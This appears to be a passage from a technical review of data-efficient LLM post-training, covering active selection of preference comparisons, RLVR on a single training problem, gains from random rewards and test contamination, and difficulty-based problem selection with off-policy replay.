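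10 · (n/20,000)^(k − 1)

At a million labels, this gives a saving of about 1,000-fold, but the result is very sensitive to k. The saving would be about 340-fold if k were 1.9, and about 70-fold if k were 1.5.

The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one label each, so the offline curve has to be extrapolated to 5,000 times that many labels. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of offline labels would match the other method, and the ratio would be meaningless. The tenfold saving was measured in simulation, but the thousandfold saving depends on the curve's shape in a range nobody has tested.

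Aouad and colleagues proved the logarithmic ceiling on what comparisons can achieve only for pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and they leave adaptive choice to future work. Their simplified model shows how much adaptive choice might help. In the easiest case, with noiseless labels and every answer suitable for every prompt, 5,000 fixed comparisons brought a gain of 2.5 standard deviations. A knock-out tournament, where only winners go on to the next round, can use the same number of labels to find the best of 5,001 answers, for a gain of about 3.7. Ranking that many answers by comparing every pair would take 12.5 million labels. In this case, adaptive choice brings a policy closer to the ceiling of 4.3 but not above it.

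### Earlier experiments

Asghari and colleagues estimate that methods in earlier research reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. Those experiments, too, relied on simulated judges or existing labels.

Several of the same researchers had already reported a tenfold reduction in labels in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). They kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only a reward model with ten heads, which they used to pick the best of 100 sampled answers. They tested several ways of choosing which answers to compare, including the highest-variance rule that the 2026 study adopted.

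Double Thompson sampling worked best. It picks one of the ten heads at random and takes the answer that head scores highest. It then draws other heads until one scores a different answer highest, and the judge compares the two answers. An answer is therefore normally compared only if at least one head scores it highest. With this method, the reward model needed about a tenth of the labels to perform as well as it did with 30,000 random comparisons.

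The highest-variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this is because the rule uses labels to resolve any uncertainty, including which of two poor answers is worse. This may matter less in the 2026 method, where the answers come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer of them are poor. In 2024, the answers always came from the same unchanged model.

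*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs for novelty instead of disagreement. It calculates how labelling each pair would change the policy's adapter weights, preferring pairs whose effect is least like that of pairs already labelled. Each round selected 50 pairs out of 3,000. Models with 2 to 7 billion parameters earned higher average rewards when trained on these pairs than on random ones, for both summaries and long answers to questions. The same reward model supplied both the labels and the scores, and each score came from only 100 prompts.

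They also found that the best comparisons depend on the model being trained. They trained two versions of Gemma-2B on the same three sets of comparisons, and the set that helped one version most helped the other least. A dataset selected for one model may therefore suit its successor poorly. According to Lin and colleagues, selection methods tend to differ less on larger models and on noisy data.

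### A guarantee on the number of questions

Theoretical work gives a reason to expect that choosing comparisons can reduce the number of labels, under strong assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that sees a new prompt in each round, proposes two answers, and decides whether to ask which is better. The paper measures the learner's regret, which is the total reward lost over all rounds because its main answer was not the best one.

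The proof assumes that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights, and that the best answer's reward exceeds every other answer's by at least a known gap Δ. The learner gives each answer an optimistic score, its estimated reward plus a margin for uncertainty, and picks the answer with the highest score. It requests a label only if the uncertainty about that answer exceeds a threshold.

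The threshold is low enough that, whenever the learner doesn't ask, its optimistic score overestimates an answer's value by less than Δ. Suppose the best answer is worth 5, the next best 4, and Δ is 1. To be chosen over the best answer, the second would need a score of at least 5, which is 1 too high. That can't happen below the threshold, so with high probability the learner loses nothing in the rounds where it doesn't ask.

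The learner also can't keep asking for labels indefinitely, because each label reduces the uncertainty about every answer with similar features, and with d features an answer can be unfamiliar in only a limited number of ways. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most proportional to d²/Δ² and the regret to d²/Δ. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. A learner that asked for a label every round would have a corresponding regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

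A language model's reward is not a weighted sum of known features, and nobody knows Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues therefore built a simpler, practical version that their proof does not cover. It uses DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. If the policy's implied rewards for two answers differ by more than 1.5 (82% confidence), the program trains on the policy's own prediction. Otherwise, it looks up the real label.

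On a dataset of 62,000 comparisons, this version used 32,000 labels. A 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO with all the labels and 57.3 before training. But ordinary DPO had already reached 58.6 after 35,700 labels, so the second half of the dataset added almost nothing, regardless of how the labels were chosen. The active method's lead also comes entirely from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It averaged 61.7 on the other five, compared with 62.0 for DPO stopped at 35,700 labels.

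The gain may have come from training on the policy's own predictions for the pairs it was confident about, rather than from choosing which pairs to label. When Ji and colleagues left the confident pairs out, the average score fell to about 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, which is no better than ordinary DPO.

In the theoretical paper *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the standard selection criteria, which come from the design of statistical experiments, don't suit preference learning. They report better label efficiency from two algorithms designed for it.

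### Searching beyond the likely answers

All these methods choose among answers that the policy has already produced. If the best answer is very rare, it may never be among them. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this can defeat online DPO even when there are only two possible answers. For a small KL coefficient β, there is a reference model from which online DPO can stay at least 0.125 below the best achievable objective for as many as

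½ · exp(1/(8β))

comparisons. At β = 0.02 this is about 260 comparisons, and at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. A small β allows the best policy to be very different from the reference model, but it does nothing to help training find that policy.

XPO adds a term to the DPO objective that lowers the probability of answers sampled from the reference model, leaving more probability for answers that the policy would otherwise rarely try. Under certain assumptions, the number of comparisons XPO needs provably does not grow exponentially as β shrinks.

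In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and an AI judge, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, compared with 27.3 for the same training without the extra term. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that results can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so these gains could be due to chance. They also report performance comparable to a model that used "4×" the data, but that figure refers to sampled answers, not labels. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a related 2026 paper, reports consistent improvements from a bonus that depends on the data collected so far.

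### When random pairs do as well

The clearest negative result comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times longer. The study ran online DPO on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using prompts that tested harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

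Their explanation is that answers sampled from the current policy are already varied and relevant, so a random pair is usually informative enough. This could also apply to Asghari and colleagues' method. But Oh and colleagues tested a very different selection rule, which first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. These are the pairs whose outcomes the policy can already predict best. Lin and colleagues had found that a similar rule did worse than random selection on one of their models, and gave this predictability as a likely reason.

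The three invented pairs from earlier show how much the rules differ. The table uses the mean prediction as a single reward model's prediction.

| Rule | Study | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in predicted reward | Oh and colleagues | A (all heads predict 0.95) |
| Difference below a threshold | Ji and colleagues | B and C |
| Largest disagreement between heads | Asghari and colleagues | B (half predict 0.2, half 0.8) |

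Only the last rule can tell B from C, because a prediction of 0.5 could mean either ignorance or truly even odds. This may be why simpler measures of uncertainty often disappoint. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) studied ranking finished models, not training them. It found that choosing the prompts with the most uncertain outcomes, or those on which the models' answers differed most in wording, did consistently worse than choosing at random.

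Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of active selection. When they used random pairs to train Gemma-2B to be harmless, some runs collapsed, and the model's average score on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge. With active selection, the score barely changed. The effect was much smaller on the stronger models.

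## Can a single training problem be enough?

RLVR needs problems with known answers, which are scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems including that one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

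Other researchers soon found that the same family of models also improved when trained with random rewards. Since then, most of the debate has been about what such training adds to a model and how much the model could already do.

### The problem and its answer key

The headline scores come from training on a geometry problem. Training on an algebra problem, which Wang and colleagues describe in more detail, worked almost as well, with 72.8% on MATH-500 and an average of 35.0%. In the algebra problem, the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. The pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds at 8 miles per hour, and the model has to find the wind speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

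If the rule is P = kAV³, the first set of figures gives k = 4/(2 × 8³) = 1/256. The second gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.7. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

The untrained model nearly always got as far as the cube root. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% gave 12.8, the rewarded answer, so at first most correct answers received no reward. But 6.3% of the roughly 1,000 answers sampled at each step is more than 60 rewarded answers, which is plenty for GRPO to learn from.

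Changing the answer key from 12.8 to 12.7 made little difference to the best MATH-500 score (73.4%, against 74.8%). Changing it to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, lowered the score to 57.0%. With a key of 929725, which the model never produced, the score was 64.4%. The key of 4 probably did more harm because training could reinforce the bad reasoning that led to that answer. The 64.4% score is the first reason to doubt the headline result, since the model gained 28 points without ever earning a reward.

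### Over a million sampled answers

To fill a training batch, the program copied the problem 128 times, and the policy answered each copy eight times, for a total of 1,024 sampled answers per step. The average score peaked at step 1,540 for the sail problem, after about 1.6 million answers, and at step 2,000 for the geometry problem, after about 2 million. The run on 1,209 problems sampled as many answers per step and peaked at step 1,560. Using one problem saved no computing time, and Wang and colleagues note that it may take more.

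They also needed the other 1,208 problems to find these two. They trained the model on the whole set for 500 steps and recorded its success rate on each problem in every pass. They then ranked the problems by the variance of each one's success rate across passes, which they call the historical variance. A problem that goes from 10% to 50% to 90% over three passes has a variance of 0.107, and one that stays at 50% has a variance of zero. The sail problem ranked first and the geometry problem thirteenth.

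The ranking mattered less than one would expect. Wang and colleagues tried 14 problems one at a time, and 12 of them, including the lowest-ranked (36 points), raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer key (18 points) and one that was too hard for the model (9 points).

All these scores somewhat overstate the benefit of training, because the researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version that did best on the tests themselves. They did the same for the run on 1,209 problems, so the comparison is still fair, but gaps of a few points mean little. Saving the untrained model at a different numerical precision was alone enough to change its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%.

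### Improvement after the model has learned the answer

Before step 100, the policy was already solving its one training problem almost every time, but its average score over the six tests kept rising. It rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement post-saturation generalization.

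The policy overfit only after about 1,400 steps, when its answers to the sail problem turned into a jumble of languages and code fragments with the correct working mixed in. Its answers to other problems stayed readable, and at step 1,860 it still scored 74% on MATH-500.

The policy kept learning after step 100, even though it was by then answering the training problem correctly, because the training included an entropy bonus. This term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens, which kept its answers varied and occasionally made one wrong. GRPO could learn from groups that included a wrong answer, whereas it learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct.

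Wang and colleagues suggest that the known problem then acts as a check on the policy's exploration, since training penalizes any new way of writing that breaks a solution the policy already has. They leave a proper test of this idea to future work, but it fits their finding that scores barely improved after step 150 when they removed the entropy bonus.

### Learning to finish an answer

The starting score was so low partly because the model often failed to give an answer. It was supposed to put its final answer in a box, but only 60% of its responses on MATH-500 contained one. As many as 40% ended in repetition. When asked for the roots of an equation, it kept repeating "Highlight" and never gave a result. A model with this fault can raise its score a great deal just by learning to finish its answers.

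To see how much of the gain came from this, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a reward for any boxed answer, right or wrong. They also tried putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt as an example, without training the model.

| Method | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem as an example in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
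| Sail problem, reward for any boxed answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Sail problem, reward for matching the key | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for any boxed answer | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for matching the key | 73.6% | 35.9% |

With the sail problem, rewarding the model only for boxing its answer produced 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the gain in the average. With the full set, the shares were 77% and 61%. So training on one problem and training on 1,209 give similar scores largely because both fix the same fault, and almost any problem is enough to fix it. The rest of the gain in the average is 5.8 points for the sail problem and 7.2 points for the full set.

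This remaining gain seems to be real. When the researchers cut the sail problem down to its last step, "Calculate the cube root of 2,048", the average reached only 30.0%, barely above the result from rewarding boxed answers. Working through the full problem evidently contributed something that practicing the last step did not.

For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, however, prompting achieved most of the gain that training did. With the sail problem and the model's own solution in the prompt, the average rose from 22.4% to 37.4% without any change to the weights. Training on the problem raised it to 40.2%. Prompting with the four examples that Qwen's developers recommend gave only 21.7%.

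Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar but broader criticism. In seven popular papers on RL for language models, including this one, they found that the scores reported for untrained models were often well below those in official releases or standardised tests. Better prompts and sampling settings might therefore have achieved the same gains. For example, according to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, filling the prompt with meaningless placeholder text improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4% and worked better than Qwen's own default prompt.

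### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the one-problem study, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with progressively less informative rewards.

| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to one problem | 26.0 |
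| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct rewards. They also did better than rewarding boxed answers, so learning the format can't be the whole explanation here. The one-problem result looks much less impressive by comparison, since it is less than five points above the result for random rewards.

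Outside the Qwen family, random and wrong rewards almost never helped. Llama and OLMo models stayed about the same or got worse, while correct rewards improved OLMo. Training on one problem also often brought no gain on other families. The uninformative rewards changed even Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data was collected.

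Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers mathematics questions by writing Python, although it can't run the code. They call this code reasoning, and it might set Qwen apart from other models. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards, whichever uninformative reward they used. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

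Writing code more often accounts for only part of the gain. If the success rates with and without code had stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, or 11.5 points above its starting score of 49.4%. The other 10 points must come from other changes, such as using code better or finishing more answers.

It also leaves open why random rewards would favour one habit over another. Each answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO. Clipping stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set margin, usually 20% of its previous value. A token at 0.5 can be pushed down to 0.4 or up to 0.6. A token at 0.85 can be pushed down only to 0.68, but its upper limit would be 1.02, so clipping never limits its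 increase. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely should therefore become more likely, along with the habits they belong to.

### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that the random rewards bring out memorized test answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0% on a test from May 2025, which was too recent to be in its pretraining data. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data, a problem known as contamination.

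They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, each a random expression that took five or ten steps to calculate. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on 300. With correct rewards, Qwen's score improved steadily and eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought small gains at most, which shrank on the longer problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

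Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. The tokens in a memorised answer are already very likely, so clipping would favour them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that such training switches the model from reasoning to recall.

Contamination is a weaker explanation for the gains from training on one problem with a nearly correct answer key. One of the six tests in that study was Minerva Math, a set of 272 undergraduate science and mathematics questions. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of them. The smaller Qwen model's score on the test rose from 8.1% to 22.1% with the reward for boxes, and to 29.8% with the reward for matching the key. With so few questions, the increase from 22.1% to 29.8% could be partly luck, but memorization is unlikely to explain it, so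 it deserves more trust than the gains on MATH-500.

### Replies from stronger models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than that of the random pushes. The calculation is inconclusive, because random pushes average out over many steps while a small consistent bias adds up. Their experiment with clipping switched off is more convincing, because random rewards still often improved the model, whereas runs with clipping sometimes made it worse.

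Clipping did change the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases, so greater certainty alone doesn't explain the gains either.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the effect is limited to Qwen's mathematics models by giving random rewards to a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Without clipping, the Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training collapsed at around step 150. The score also improved with clipping. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models this Llama model came from also show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their better evidence against memorisation is that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, did not gain as much.

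Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers, on average, an advantage of

n(G − n)/G

For 16 answers, this quantity is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are. It is also the entire benefit that accurate rewards would have brought, since random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average. The loss is smaller for a strong model because it had less to learn from the group. The formula can explain why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards, but not why they would improve.

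Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But they find that the studies agree on one practical point, that almost any reward can look useful on a test released before the model.

### The same answers, different learners

More recently, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the influence of the model from that of the answers it trains on. The researchers used two publicly released copies of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of general pretraining and the other after 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality text. Each copy generated a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned rewards at random. They then trained both copies on both sets, 16 times each.

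| Answers from | Copy trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference between the two learners. The later copy also can't have been recalling stored solutions, because the problems were synthetic.

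The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for almost all of the average gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards push the model in a random direction, which is occasionally a very good one. Identifying the lucky run requires checking the results against correct answers, so this is not a way to train a model without labels.

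In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Accuracy never exceeded 23% when they removed the instruction too. In some runs, then, the instruction was enough to bring out useful behaviour without a real question, which helps explain how one real question could do so reliably.

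They divide pretraining into three stages. Early on, even correct rewards barely help. Later, correct rewards work but random ones don't. Once the model has begun training on the selected text, random rewards can also produce large gains. Llama and OLMo may have responded so differently from Qwen in earlier studies because their training had left them at different stages.

### One problem for many subjects

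Training Wang and colleagues' model on the geometry problem alone also raised its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 mathematics problems lowered it to 42.2%. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to design a single problem that would help in as many subjects as possible, an approach they call polymath learning.

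The researchers asked several strong models to write problems combining physics, chemistry and biology. Another model listed the mathematical skills each problem required, and the researchers chose the problem that required the widest range. The task is to find the minimum number of photons of violet light needed to break all the hydrogen bonds between the strands of a DNA fragment of 11 base pairs.

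The fragment has 30 bonds, three in each of its eight G–C pairs and two in each of its three A–T pairs. At 20 kilojoules per mole, breaking them all takes 9.963 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A photon at 400 nanometres carries 4.970 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the fragment needs the energy of 2.005 photons. The answer key gives 2, but two photons fall about 0.2% short, so the correct answer is 3. As in the sail problem, the key is wrong by a rounding error.

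Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 140 steps, sampling 2,048 answers per step, or about 287,000 in total. They compared the designed problem with ordinary mathematics problems and with much larger training sets.

| Training material | Mathematics | Physics | Biology | Average of eight subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| One prealgebra problem in the prompt, no training | 22.3% | 11.2% | 40.3% | 19.4% |
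| MATH, about 8,000 problems | 37.2% | 12.8% | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| 1,389 problems selected from MATH | 38.0% | 11.6% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| One prealgebra problem | 38.0% | 17.4% | 51.7% | 29.2% |
| One geometry problem | 15.5% | 9.9% | 55.1% | 23.8% |

The DNA problem reportedly did better than the individual mathematics problems. But the starting scores suggest that learning to give an answer accounts for much of the improvement here too. Many of the test questions outside mathematics are multiple choice with up to ten options, so guessing would score around 10%. A model that scores 5.1% in biology is mostly failing to choose an option. Putting one worked example in the prompt raised that score to 40.3%, and the average gain from doing so was more than half the average gain from training on the prealgebra problem. The geometry problem probably didn't teach the model biology, especially as it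 made the model worse at mathematics.

Still, one problem beat the larger sets on average, and by about five points in physics. Li and colleagues attribute this to the range of skills in a problem. The geometry result shows that the choice of problem mattered. But as in the earlier study, choosing the natural problems relied on a previous training run over a full dataset.

### How few problems are enough?

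Wang and colleagues trained several other models on the sail problem, and the results varied considerably. The last column shows the gain from one problem as a share of the gain from 1,209 problems.

| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
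| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |

Training on one problem came close to matching the full set only for the two specialised mathematics models. For the others, it produced about 60% of the full set's gain, although the Llama model gained too little in either case for its percentage to be meaningful. Training on sixteen problems produced 95% of the full gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 90% for the DeepSeek model. A handful of problems is a safer choice than one and takes hardly any more work to prepare.

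Correct answer keys for those few problems matter more than a large number of problems. When Wang and colleagues replaced 60% of the keys in the full set with random wrong ones, the average score for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong, it fell to 31.2%, lower than after training on the sail problem alone, even though about 120 problems still had correct keys.

But a developer with only one problem could not have obtained these results. Accuracy on the training problem reaches almost 100% within 100 steps, so it doesn't indicate when to stop training. The best model came more than 1,400 steps later, and the researchers found it by testing on six benchmarks with a total of 1,547 questions with answers. The method reduces the number of problems needed for training but not for testing.

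The result is better evidence of what the model could already do than of how little data training needs. A question about wind on a sail can't teach geometry, number theory and probability, yet scores rose in all three, so the model must already have been able to solve many of those problems. This agrees with the comparisons of models before and after RLVR, in which training mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve. More problems won't necessarily help a model that lacks this ability, and the lack may not show in its starting score. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, two copies of OLMo-2 each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training. With the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

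## Which problems and sampled answers teach the most?

Training on one problem relied on the policy still getting it wrong occasionally, because GRPO learns only from groups of sampled answers that include both right and wrong ones. With thousands of problems to choose from, a developer can focus sampling on the problems most likely to produce such groups.

### Why middling problems carry the most signal

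If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight sampled answers include both right and wrong ones is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 99% at a success rate of 0.5, 34% at 0.95 and 8% at 0.01.

The success rate also affects the size of the update. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the average, a right answer has an advantage of about 1 − p and a wrong one about −p. The average squared advantage is then

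p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0.5. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, prove a similar result for the expected squared length of the gradient.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The squared advantages in a mixed group of eight then always sum to eight, so the average strength of the signal depends only on how likely a group is to be mixed.

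| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | p(1 − p), as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 64% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 19% |

With the division, a problem that the policy solves 80% of the time is nearly as useful as one it solves half the time, so avoiding problems it almost always or almost never solves matters more than finding ones it solves exactly 50% of the time.

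The division gives extra weight to rare successes, so GRPO with large groups in effect maximises arcsin(√p) instead of p, a result that *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) cites. On that scale, going from 1% to 6% counts about as much as going from 50% to 65%. But the extra weight doesn't make up for the lost groups. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 901 problems through five GRPO runs. Problems labelled unlearnable gave uniform groups 68% of the time, compared with 21% for easy ones. Mixed groups from the unlearnable problems got only about 17% more weight than those from the easy ones.

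Training on hard problems alone can do badly. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), hard subsets lowered three models' average scores by 1 to 11 points. Medium-difficulty subsets beat the full data by only 0.5 to 1 point.

### A sixfold reduction in problems

An early attempt to find the useful problems came from Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,523 mathematics problems and recorded the reward for each problem in every pass. They then scored each problem by how closely its rewards followed the average:

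s = 1 − Σ(r − m)² / Σ(1 − m)²

Here r is the problem's reward in a given pass, m is the average reward over all problems in that pass, and the sums run over the passes. Suppose m goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.7 over three passes. A problem whose reward goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.98. A problem with a reward of 1 in every pass scores 0, and one with a reward of 0 in every pass scores 0.20. Keeping only the problems that scored above 0.6 left 1,389, about a sixth of the total.

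A new model trained on those 1,389 problems averaged 58.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 57.0% for the full set and 49.4% for 1,389 random problems. But the selection required answer keys for all 8,523 problems and a complete training run on them, so only later runs can use fewer problems.

The poor result for random problems may also be unusual. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), training on a random 10% of the data in each phase reached 68.0%, compared with 69.4% for the full data and 70.3% for problems selected by their estimated influence on the model. Random selection was thus 1.4 points below the full data, while in *LIMR* it was 7.6 points below.

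### Estimating difficulty during training

A problem's difficulty changes as the policy improves, so a list made before training goes out of date. One remedy is to sample answers to extra problems and throw away the uniform groups, but, as *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out, this pays for answers that training never uses. Sun and colleagues predict the difficulty first:

1. Every two steps, the policy answers 256 random questions several times each, which gives a failure rate for each question.
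2. A small network compares every other question with these 256 and predicts its failure rate as a weighted average, with the most similar questions counting most. This takes 1.7 seconds for 10,000 questions.
3. The program favours questions with predicted failure rates near 0.5.
4. The policy answers 256 of these, and the program fills the rest of the 512-question batch with stored answers from recent steps.

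In tests on six combinations of model and dataset, using three Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, the method took 23% to 62% less time than ordinary GRPO to reach the accuracy GRPO had after 60 steps. The average saving was 41%.

Most of the time saved came from needing fewer steps. Each step was only 11% to 13% faster, even though half of the batch came from storage, because sampling took only about half of each step and the reference questions added more of it. They add an average of 128 questions per step, so the policy answers 384 instead of 512. Over a whole run, the number of sampled answers falls by roughly a third to two thirds. The number of problems doesn't fall, because the method chooses from a pool of thousands with known answers.

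### Correcting for old answers

Reusing stored answers introduces a bias, because the policy gradient is an average over the current policy's answers and the stored ones came from an earlier version. Suppose the earlier policy used algebra in half of its answers and guesswork in the other half, while the current policy uses algebra in 80% and guesswork in 20%. Training on the stored answers without correcting for this would give guesswork two and a half times the weight it should have.

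The standard correction multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance weight:

ρ = current probability / probability when sampled

Algebra gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and guesswork 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which restores the eight-to-two ratio.

This removes the bias but adds noise, because a few answers with large weights can dominate the update. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure this effect by the effective sample size, n / (1 + Var(ρ)). The variance in the example is 0.36, so ten old answers are worth about 7.4 new ones. They also show that the effective sample size is at most n · exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the current and earlier policies. When the KL divergence is 3 nats, 100 old answers are worth at most five new ones.

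The exact weight for a long answer is a product of hundreds of token ratios. If each of 500 tokens became 1% more probable, the weight would be about 145. Sun and colleagues therefore weight each token by its own ratio and clip that ratio, as PPO does. This is more stable but leaves some bias, since it ignores how likely the current policy is to write the preceding text.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, found when that omission becomes harmful. They sampled answers in four large stages, each supplying 1,024 updates instead of the usual four or so. With ordinary clipping, accuracy levelled off early because so many tokens were excluded from the updates. With much looser clipping, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to low-scoring answers in which one token had become extremely unlikely. Training kept adjusting the tokens after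 it, even though the policy would almost never write the text leading up to them.

Dropping those answers prevented the collapse. The resulting method matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by about a third on average. The policy generates just as many answers, but saves time by generating them in large batches instead of constantly switching between sampling and training.

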